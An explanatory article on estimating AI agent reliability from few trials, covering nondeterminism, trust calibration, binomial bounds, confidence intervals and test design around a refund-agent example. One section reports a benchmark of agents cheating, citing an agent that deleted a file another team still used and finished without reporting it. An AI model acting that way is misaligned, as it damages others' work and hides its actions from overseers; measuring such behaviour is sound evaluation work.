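# Judging the reliability of an AI system from a handful of trials

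## Why the same AI system gives different results, and what well-placed trust means

Many AI systems used in offices run on language models, which produce text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Such a system can give different results for the same request, which engineers call nondeterminism (a nondeterministic system is also called stochastic). This matters most in an agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. People deciding how far to depend on an agent usually watch it work a few times and go by what they saw. How much they can conclude from this depends on why the results vary and what exactly they want to know.

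Suppose an online shop is considering an agent to process refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the shop's refund policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the case to a member of staff. The office manager tries it on a test request in which a customer wants to return a kettle he bought twenty days ago. The policy allows thirty days, and the agent correctly pays the refund. She repeats the test three more times, resetting the order and sending the same message each time. The agent pays on the second and third runs, but on the fourth it refuses and tells the customer that the fourteen-day limit has passed. The shop's fourteen-day limit applies only to sale items, and the kettle was not a sale item.

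Each of these attempts is a run, or trial, in which the system tries one task once and either succeeds or fails. The manager could see no change between the third run and the fourth.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A component called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The decoder usually picks at random according to these probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.2 is chosen about one time in five.

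Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, work through a toy version of this lottery for a refund agent. The agent has four candidate moves, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of candidate *i* is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the candidate's score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the lottery favours high scores. The same four scores give these probabilities, rounded, at three temperatures:

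| First move | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

At a temperature of 1, this agent would start by looking up the order in a little under two-thirds of runs and would deny the request outright in about one run in fifty. A real model chooses from tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens and needs several to express a move like "look up the order", but the arithmetic is the same.

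As the temperature falls towards zero, the top-scoring token takes nearly all the probability. The formula is undefined at exactly zero, so at that setting software usually just picks the top-scoring token every time. Even then, the output is often not perfectly repeatable. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns programmers in its documentation that even at zero "the results will not be fully deterministic".

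The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to so large a number. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server saves time by processing many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses an order of addition to suit the batch's size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. The same request can therefore get very slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

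Usually this makes no difference. But when two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digit can swap them, and all the later text then builds on a different token. In an example from Thinking Machines, a model's texts about the physicist Richard Feynman were identical up to his birthplace, which some gave as "Queens, New York" and others as "New York City". The effect may be worse in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how rounding differences in early tokens can lead these models to quite different chains of thought. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding may also affect results above zero temperature, because it shifts the probabilities used to pick each token at random.

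An operator that runs its own servers can keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, using software published by Thinking Machines, though this makes the system somewhat slower. Customers of a commercial service mostly can't control the order. They are also losing control of the temperature, which they could set to zero as a partial remedy. Google now tells developers to remove the setting from requests to its newer Flash models, and according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation, that model ignores any value a customer supplies. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, reports the same of Claude Opus 4.7 in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

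An agent adds sources of variation unrelated to the random choice of tokens. The manager sent the same message four times, but the model also received whatever the agent had retrieved, such as the order record, passages from the refund policy, and perhaps notes from earlier cases. If a search of the policy returned the paragraph on sale items first on the fourth run, the model was working from different material. Web pages and databases also change between runs. A tool can time out, after which the agent may try again or carry on without the information. Any of these could explain the refusal, as could an unlucky draw at an early token. To find out which, the manager would need a log of every step, including what the agent retrieved and what each tool returned, which Hydari and Iqbal recommend keeping.

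Small differences also grow as a run goes on. In a chat, a different token may only change the phrasing, but in an agent, a few tokens separate a call that looks up an order from a call that escalates the case. That action determines what the agent sees next, which affects its next decision. If a task takes twenty steps, and each step independently has a 2% chance of going wrong beyond repair, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. An agent that looks nearly faultless at each step could therefore fail on a third of its tasks. This is a rough illustration, not a forecast, because real steps are not independent and agents can catch and correct some of their own mistakes.

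Finally, the provider may change the model, with or without notice. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists several differences from the previous model that take effect even if customers don't change their code. For example, the default level of "effort", which controls how much the model thinks before answering, went from high to medium. Cohere, another model provider, lets developers fix a seed, a number that makes the random sampling come out the same way each time, but cautions that "under-the-hood updates" to the model may invalidate it. An update can change the success rate itself, whereas sampling only scatters results around it. After such a change, the manager's old trials no longer measure the system she is using.

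An agent's run should replay exactly if the model, input, seed, tool results and order of calculation are all the same. Engineers use such replays to track down faults. But a replay doesn't show how often the agent will succeed once customers are writing to it and its surroundings are changing.

### Three questions that one success seems to answer

After the first refund went through, the manager might well have told a colleague "it works". That phrase runs together three separate questions:

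- Is this answer right?
- Would the agent succeed if it did the same task again?
- Would it succeed at other tasks?

She can check whether an answer is right by opening the order, reading the policy, and seeing that twenty days is less than thirty. She doesn't need the agent's record for this, because a poor agent still gives some right answers, and a good record would not have made the fourth run's refusal correct. The record matters when checking is too slow or too expensive, since she then has to judge an answer by how often similar answers turn out to be right.

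To find out how likely the kettle request is to succeed again, she has to repeat it, and three successes in a row are weaker evidence than most people suppose. But even after a hundred repeats, she would know very little about how the agent handles a customer whose parcel arrived damaged, one who has lost the receipt, or one who asks about two orders in a single message. She has to try those cases separately. A tester with time for only a few runs therefore has to choose between repeating a task and varying it.

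### Success rate, consistency and reliability

The *success rate* is the long-run share of runs that succeed, either for one task or averaged over a stated set of tasks. If the agent would handle the kettle request correctly in 90 of every 100 runs, its success rate on that task is 90%. The manager never observes this rate, and her three successes in four runs are only an estimate of it. An average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of simple returns and 50% of damage claims. Its overall rate is 70% in a shop that gets equal numbers of each, and 86% in a shop where nine requests in ten are simple returns and the rest are damage claims.

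*Consistency* is the extent to which repeated runs of the same task give the same result, whether right or wrong. For example, a second agent working from an old copy of the policy, in which every item has a fourteen-day limit, would wrongly refuse the kettle refund every time and still be perfectly consistent.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for consistency. Each task is scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and the consistency score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. On the kettle request, the manager's agent, which succeeded three times in four, scores 0.25, while the agent with the outdated policy, which fails every time, scores 1. This is not a defect in the formula, because correctness is measured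 separately, but it means that agreement between runs is poor evidence that the answer is right. A single careful check will expose a consistent error but may miss an occasional one. If nobody makes that check, the consistent error spoils every case it affects.

*Reliability*, the broadest of these terms, is how dependably a system does what its users ask. It includes the system's success rate, its consistency, and how predictable and severe its failures are. Suppose two agents each fail on one refund in twenty. One fails only on orders in foreign currencies, when it sends the customer an unnecessary form. The other can fail on any order and sometimes pays out ten times the price. Few shops would hesitate to choose the first despite the equal success rates, because its failures are more predictable and less severe.

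Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" a little differently. Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divide it into consistency, robustness (whether performance holds up when, say, a customer rephrases the request or a tool breaks), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much harm its failures do). They exclude the average success rate, so a weak system can count as reliable within its limits. This separation is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether more capable agents are also steadier. A shop deciding whether to hand over its refunds also needs to know the success rate, so the broader meaning, which includes it, suits the shop better.

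### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust* is a user's belief about how likely the system is to succeed, and the resulting willingness to depend on it. *Reliance* is what the user does, such as accepting an output, delegating a task or skipping a check. If the manager believes the agent gets nine in ten simple returns right, and is comfortable with that for cheap items, she trusts it to that degree. When she switches off the approval step for refunds under £50, she relies on it.

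The distinction comes from research on industrial automation, as does the idea that trust can be well or badly matched to a machine. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research and gave the field much of its vocabulary, crediting the idea of calibration to earlier work, including a 1987 paper by Muir. It describes pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

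*Calibrated trust* matches the system's actual success rate on the tasks it is given. If the agent gets nine in ten simple returns right and the manager expects about one in ten to go wrong, her trust is calibrated. *Overtrust* means believing the system is more reliable than it is, as when she decides after three good runs that the agent does not make mistakes. *Undertrust*, which Lee and See call distrust, is the opposite error. She makes it if she decides after the fourth run that the agent is useless, although it would have handled most of her requests correctly.

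Trust can also be too general. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for how much a person's trust differs between the system's tasks, and "temporal specificity" for how closely it follows changes in the system's capability over time and across situations. The manager's trust lacks functional specificity if the kettle refund makes her confident about damage claims. It lacks temporal specificity if she still relies on her spring trials after the provider replaces the model in the summer.

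Trust influences how much people rely on a machine but doesn't fully determine it. Lee and See note that operators sometimes trust a machine and still don't use it, because they have no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. People may also rely on a system they don't trust, as when a clerk with two hundred requests waiting approves whatever the agent proposes. How much reliance is justified also depends on the stakes. A 90% success rate may be good enough for £5 refunds but far too low for £5,000 ones, so the same calibrated belief can justify delegating the small refunds and checking every large one.

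*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong outputs and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. The review also describes a problem with judging each case by its outcome. If an AI system is right far more often than its user, and the user is unsure of the answer, following the system is sensible even in a case where it turns out to be wrong. On this view, a user's reliance should be judged by whether she could expect the system to do better than she would, so one bad refund does not show that she was foolish to delegate.

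All of this assumes that someone can tell a success from a failure. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have applied calibration well beyond the settings it was developed for, to decisions where the goals are unclear and no one can say, even afterwards, what the correct answer was. If the manager asked an AI system whether the shop should have a more generous refund policy, it is hard to see what success rate her trust should match. Refund requests are easier to judge because the written policy settles most of them, and she can mark each run as right or wrong.

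## What a few trials can and cannot establish

The manager can mark each refund as right or wrong, so her trials give a count of three successes in four runs. That count is easier to interpret if we assume that the agent has one fixed success rate on the task and that the runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Real runs can break both assumptions, for example when a slow database makes every run in an afternoon fail, and the count is then usually weaker evidence than it looks.

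### How often good and bad agents produce the same results

If *p* is the success rate, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly *s* successes in *n* runs:

P(s successes in n runs) = C(n, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s)

Here C(n, s) is the number of orders in which the successes could have come. For three successes in four runs it is 4, because any of the four runs could have been the failure. The chance of that result is therefore 4p³(1 − p), which is 29% for an agent with a 90% success rate and 25% for an agent with a 50% success rate. The manager's four runs barely distinguish between these two agents.

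When every run succeeds, the formula simplifies to p^n. The table shows how often agents of different reliability would complete a short test without a failure.

| Success rate | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Most shops would find an agent that handles refunds correctly only 70% of the time unusable, but it will pass all five trials of a five-trial test about one time in six. A manager who rejects any agent that fails at least one of the five trials will also reject a good agent, one that succeeds 95% of the time, in about 23% of tests.

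It is easier to refute a claim of near-perfection with a few runs than to support one. Suppose the agent's vendor had advertised a 99% success rate on simple returns. An agent that good would fail at least once in four runs only about 4% of the time, so the wrongly refused kettle return is fairly strong evidence against the claim, at least for that request. It is much weaker evidence about whether the true rate is 60% or 90%.

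### From a count to an estimate

The table shows what results to expect from a known success rate. The manager has to work backward from her results to the success rate, which she can do with Bayes' rule. For each possible success rate, she multiplies how plausible it seemed before the trials by how often it would produce the results she saw.

Suppose a buyer thinks her agent is equally likely to have a success rate of 70% or 95%, and it then passes all five of its trials. The better agent would do this 77% of the time and the worse one 17% of the time, so the odds are now about 4.6 to 1 that she has the better one. Her belief that she has it should rise from 50% to 82%, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that she has the worse one.

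In practice the success rate *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, so she needs a prior, or starting belief, spread over that whole range. Statisticians often use the Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which has density proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) and mean a/(a + b). Seeing *s* successes in *n* runs multiplies the density by p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). The exponents add, so Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s). In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) interpret such a prior as equivalent to earlier data with *a* occurrences in *a + b* cases.

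Setting both parameters to 1 gives the uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally plausible. The mean after the trials is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century when he asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow. It also gives the chance that the next run succeeds, which is 67% after the manager's three successes in four runs. With no failures, the chance is 80% after three runs, 86% after five, and 92% after ten.

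The manager may know more than the uniform prior assumes. Perhaps the shop has used a similar agent on similar returns, and it got 18 of 20 right. If she thinks that record carries over fully, she could start from Beta(18, 2). A colleague who has watched several agents struggle with refunds might start from Beta(4, 6). Their estimates would move as follows:

| Result | Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Hopeful, Beta(18, 2) | Sceptical, Beta(4, 6) |
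|---|---|---|---|
| Before any runs | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| 3 of 4 | 67% | 88% | 50% |
| 5 of 5 | 86% | 92% | 60% |
| 90 of 100 | 89% | 90% | 85% |

After five runs, the two colleagues still disagree by 32 percentage points, even though both have done the arithmetic correctly. After a hundred runs, the gap is about five points.

Researchers disagree about how much existing knowledge to put into the prior. Winkler and colleagues argue for using everything one knows. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. With a prior centred on the old agent's record, they estimate the new risk at 0.022%. A uniform prior would give 1 in 169, or about 0.6%, which is four times the known risk of the old agent. They also point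 out that no prior is neutral. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), has as good a claim to neutrality as the uniform one, but after ten successes in ten runs it gives an expected failure rate of 4.5%, compared with 8.3% under the uniform prior.

By contrast, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use uniform priors so that the test results alone determine the answer. They accept that an informed prior can give a tighter estimate, but warn that the information behind it is often unreliable and the choice hard to justify. Both positions seem reasonable for different purposes. A published test result should not depend on the tester's hopes, but a manager making her own decision should not ignore a relevant record. She should give less weight to a less relevant one, since eighteen successes on damage claims, or with last year's model, are much weaker evidence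 than eighteen on the task in front of her. To do this, she can scale both parameters down, say to Beta(4.5, 0.5), which has the same mean but the weight of only five runs.

### What an unbroken run of successes rules out

It is possible to avoid priors altogether by asking how bad an agent could be and still have a reasonable chance of producing the results. The usual convention sets "reasonable" at 5%. After *n* successes in *n* runs, the borderline success rate L satisfies L^n = 0.05, so

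L = 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent succeeds in every trial, the exact one-sided 95% lower bound on its true success rate is about 37% after three trials, 55% after five and 74% after ten. An agent that gets nearly two requests in three wrong would still pass all three runs of a three-run test about one time in twenty.

The 95% means that if testers used this method over and over, the bound would be at or below the true success rate at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular agent is at least that good. To calculate that probability, the manager again needs a prior. With the uniform prior, she could be 95% sure that the success rate is above 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is the bound the original method would give after one more successful run. For the same three results, this is 47%, 61% and 76%.

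For longer tests there is a shortcut, the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. If *f* is the failure rate, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When *f* is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. After 100 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

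Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons for samples above 30, and note that it is still close at 20, where it gives 15% against an exact 14%. In tests as short as the manager's, its bound is much too high. After five clean runs it gives an upper bound of 60% on the failure rate, when the exact bound is 45%, and after three it gives 100%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, found that 3/(n + 1.7) stays within about 1% of the exact bound down to three trials. Turpin, Patin and colleagues, in *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval*, suggest e^(−3/n) for the lower bound on the success rate. After five clean runs this gives 54.9%, which matches the exact bound to one decimal place.

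The same equation gives the number of runs a test needs. To support a success rate of R with 95% confidence, the manager needs the smallest *n* for which R^n is no more than 0.05. The last column shows how many runs she would need if she allowed one failure.

| Success rate to support | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
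| 99% | 299 | 473 |

She has to choose a row and column before she starts. If she plans for 29 clean runs, sees a failure, and then extends the test to 46 runs, she has given a bad agent a second chance to pass, and her confidence falls below 95%.

Good agents also often fail these tests. An agent with a true success rate of 95% is well above 90%, but it has only a 23% chance of completing 29 runs without a failure. To recognise such an agent most of the time, a tester needs a longer test that allows some failures.

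### Error bars for small samples

When some runs succeed and others fail, testers usually report a share with an error bar around it. The textbook method takes the observed share, written p̂, and adds and subtracts

1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Four runs are too few for this to hold well. They can give only five possible success rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, and when the true rate is near either end, the distribution of results is lopsided, while the normal curve is symmetric. The method also estimates the spread from the same few results. For the manager's three successes out of four, it gives an interval from 33% to 117%. For three out of three, it gives 100% with no margin of error, although three correct refunds cannot prove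 that the agent never fails.

Bowyer and colleagues show both faults in a real 20-question test of how well models use tools. They then simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known success rates and measured how often 95% intervals contained the true value. The textbook interval did so less than 95% of the time at every size, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

A larger sample does not reliably fix the problem either. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the textbook interval's coverage exactly and found that it rises and falls as the number of trials increases. For an event with a probability of 50%, coverage is 95.3% with 17 trials but 91.9% with 40. For an event that happens once in 200 trials, a respectable failure rate for an agent, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2%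 at 592.

Better methods are available in standard software. The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve but turns the question round. It includes every success rate that would make the observed share unsurprising, and uses the spread that each of those rates would itself produce. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, applies the binomial formula directly, as the lower bound above did. The Bayesian interval takes the middle 95% of the Beta distribution after updating. These are the intervals for some results that a manager might see, using a uniform prior for the Bayesian one:

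| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 33–117% | 30–95% | 19–99% | 28–95% |
| 5 of 5 | 100–100% | 57–100% | 48–100% | 54–100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 72–100% | 69–100% | 72–100% |
| 18 of 20 | 77–103% | 70–97% | 68–99% | 70–97% |

The exact two-sided interval for five successes in five trials starts at 48%, below the one-sided bound of 55% given earlier. It starts lower because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the one-sided bound allows the full 5% at the lower end.

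Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider the exact one wider than it needs to be. Brown and colleagues also favour Wilson for samples of 40 or fewer, along with a Bayesian interval that starts from the Jeffreys prior. The exact interval's extra width does buy a guarantee, since its coverage never falls below 95%, and a tester may want that if an error would be costly. Someone with only a pocket calculator can add two successes and two failures to the count and then use the textbook formula. Three out of four becomes five out of eight, and the interval runs from 29% to 96%, close to Wilson's. (After an unbroken run of successes this can still overshoot 100%, and the user should just cut it off there.)

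Whichever method she picks, the manager will find that 18 successes in 20 runs are compatible with an agent that fails three times in ten. Comparing two agents is harder still, because both success rates are uncertain. Suppose one agent passes five out of five trials and another passes four out of five. Bowyer and colleagues describe how to compare them by drawing success rates at random from each agent's updated Beta distribution and counting how often the first agent's rate is higher. With uniform priors, it is higher about 77% of the time, so the agent with the worse score still has nearly one chance in four of being the better one.

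### Ten runs of four current models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

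The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Suppose someone tried each model ten times, picking a scenario at random for each run. If *r* is the cheating rate, the chance of seeing no cheating is (1 − r)^10.

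| Model | Cheating rate | Chance of no cheating in 10 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 92% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 66% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 43% | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.005% | 4 |

Ten runs would almost certainly catch Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating, and four would usually be enough. But ten runs of each model would not reliably rank the other three. For example, the measured cheating rates of Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon differ by a factor of two. If those rates are accurate, ten runs of each would put the two models in the correct order only about 43% of the time. They would tie about 40% of the time, and in the remaining 17% the model that cheats more would appear to cheat less.

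Gray Swan's own test, though much larger, still leaves some of this uncertainty. Faisal reports that the company repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and that the interval for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran from 1.2% to 7.8% around a score of 4.1%. The rates also come from scenarios the company wrote to test whether agents would cheat, not from ordinary use. An agent handling refunds may meet fewer or different temptations to cheat, so the shop can't infer its own risk from the tracker.

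### How the cost of a failure sets the amount of evidence

Whether 29 clean runs are enough depends on how much a failure costs compared with preventing it, which these calculations don't include. If a clerk can check a refund for £1 of working time and catches every mistake, skipping the check saves money whenever the failure rate multiplied by the cost of a failure is less than £1. The break-even failure rate is 20% if a wrong refund costs £5, and 0.1% if it costs £1,000.

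| Cost of one failure | Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean runs until the expected rate reaches it | Clean runs until the 95% bound reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 20% | 3 | 14 |
| £100 | 1% | 98 | 299 |
| £1,000 | 0.1% | 998 | 2,995 |

The third column uses the rule of succession, which gives an expected failure rate of 1/(n + 2) after *n* clean runs. The fourth uses the exact bound. The two figures differ by a factor of three or more, so the manager's choice between them matters.

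Winkler and colleagues generally recommend using the expected rate, because a worst-case figure can distort a decision. Their example comes from Smith, a co-author, whose newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. It was the first positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. To judge how likely she was to have the disorder, they needed the test's false-positive rate. The upper bound from the rule of three gave a 1.8% chance that she had it, while the expected rate, based on a prior they had worked out with medical experts, gave 5.3%. Assuming a high false-positive rate was cautious about the test, but it made the disorder look much less likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. Bounds are also a poor way to compare options, since an agent with five clean runs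 has a lower bound of 55% on its success rate and one with fifty has a bound of 94%, even if the two are equally good.

The expected rate is therefore the better guide for small, frequent losses that average out over a year, while the bound makes more sense when a single failure could do damage that the user cannot absorb. Eypasch and colleagues examined published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were still compatible with such a disaster in from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100 operations. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on a single study of this kind. AI developers face the same question when they decide whether to release a model. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), tests that inform this decision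 measure how severe a harm would be as well as whether the model makes it more likely.

A shop is unlikely to run 2,995 trials by hand before it lets an agent pay a £1,000 refund. It can instead cap what the agent may pay without approval, which lowers the cost of a failure and so reduces the number of trials needed. The manager might let the agent pay refunds of up to £5 alone after 14 trials on such requests without a failure, and have a clerk approve anything larger. Each check by the clerk costs £1 and provides another trial on a real request.

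## Choosing the tasks and the number of repeats

The manager would learn little about £5 refunds in general from fourteen clean trials if all fourteen involved the same kettle. The calculations so far assumed that the agent has one fixed success rate, but its rate differs from request to request, and customers will send requests she has never tried. Suppose she has time for 20 runs. She could run one request 20 times, 20 requests once each, or something in between, such as four requests five times each.

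### Variation between tasks and within them

Score each run 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The scores differ partly because some requests are harder than others, and partly because the agent can get different results on the same request. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and here the variance splits into two parts that add up:

total variance = σ_b² + σ_w²

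The between-task variance, σ_b², measures how much the success rate varies from task to task. The within-task variance, σ_w², is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, where *p* is a task's success rate.

For example, suppose the agent succeeds 93% of the time on seven requests in ten, and 16% of the time on the other three. Its overall success rate is about 70%. The between-task variance is about 0.125 and the within-task variance about 0.086. The share of the total that comes from differences between tasks is the intraclass correlation, usually written ρ or ICC:

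ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

For this agent it is about 0.6. It would be 1 if every request either always succeeded or always failed, and 0 if all requests had the same success rate.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use this split to decide how to spend a fixed number of runs. If a tester runs *n* tasks *T* times each, the variance of the average score is

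σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

The manager's budget fixes *nT* at 20, so her choice affects only the first term, which is smallest when *n* is as large as possible. To estimate how the agent will do on requests in general, she should run 20 different requests once each.

The table shows how much precision she loses by repeating tasks, for an agent with a 70% success rate and an intraclass correlation of 0.6. The standard error is the typical distance between her estimate and the true rate.

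| Plan | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 20 runs | 12.4 | 1.6 | 36 points |
| 2 tasks, 10 runs each | 6.4 | 3.1 | 26 points |
| 4 tasks, 5 runs each | 3.4 | 5.9 | 19 points |
| 10 tasks, 2 runs each | 1.6 | 12.5 | 13 points |
| 20 tasks, 1 run each | 1 | 20 | 10 points |

The design effect is the factor by which repeating tasks inflates the variance. With *m* runs per task, it equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For four tasks run five times each, that is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 = 3.4. Her 20 runs therefore give about as much information about requests in general as 20/3.4, or about six, independent runs. If she calculated an error bar as though all 20 runs were independent, it would be too narrow by a factor of √3.4, or about 1.8.

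More repeats of the same task can't make up for this. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeated runs of one task can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between the repeated runs. With a correlation of 0.6, a thousand runs of the kettle request would be worth fewer than two independent runs.

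The figure of six is useful for planning, but Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting such a number into the exact interval, which needs a whole number of independent trials. It is better to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which ran 15 tasks five times each, repeatedly drew 15 tasks at random with replacement and kept all five runs of each task drawn. The resulting intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those that treated every run as independent. With only four tasks, even this method would be very rough.

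A correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same task is realistic. In October 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues ran several models up to 64 times per question on two tests, one of general assistant tasks and one of finding and combining facts from documents, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. The correlation between students in the same group is lower. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a usual range of 0 to 0.20 for studies that assign whole groups, such as seminar groups, to a teaching method.

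Mustahsan and colleagues also give an example with 400 runs, in which the standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks run four times each than with ten tasks run 40 times each. They assume a correlation of 0.83, which is higher than any they measured, but with 0.6 the reduction is still 66%.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested the advice on a large multiple-choice exam with a known answer key. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used the same budget on new questions first, then on new wordings once the questions ran out.

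However, changing a detail doesn't necessarily make a new task. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 question variants for each rule. Models tended to get all the variants of a rule right or all of them wrong, so the correlation between variants was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40. Thousands of questions therefore gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. If the manager swaps the kettle for a toaster and changes nothing else, she has probably just repeated the kettle request.

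### When to repeat a task

Sometimes the user cares about only one task. Suppose the agent also compiles the day's refunds into the same spreadsheet every evening. The manager needs to know how often that job succeeds, and trying 19 other jobs would not help her. If the job has a 90% success rate, 20 runs give a standard error of about 7 percentage points. She should still run it on different days' refunds, since the refunds will vary in use. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that variation between runs is the only noise that matters when a tester cares only about a specific set of questions. This is rarely the case, because most tests are meant to measure an ability that extends beyond their own questions.

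Repeats are also the only way to find unstable tasks. If the agent succeeds on a task half the time, a single run will make it look either solved or hopeless. Two runs will differ half the time, and five runs will include at least one success and one failure 94% of the time. Instability is harder to detect in a task with a 90% success rate, because five runs will include both outcomes only 41% of the time.

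A steady average can hide this instability. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle physics software, ran 28 tasks five times on each of ten model set-ups. A set-up's average score typically moved by little more than one percentage point from one repeat to the next. Yet in 49 of the 280 combinations of set-up and task, the agent passed on some runs and failed on others, which a user relying on that task would have noticed.

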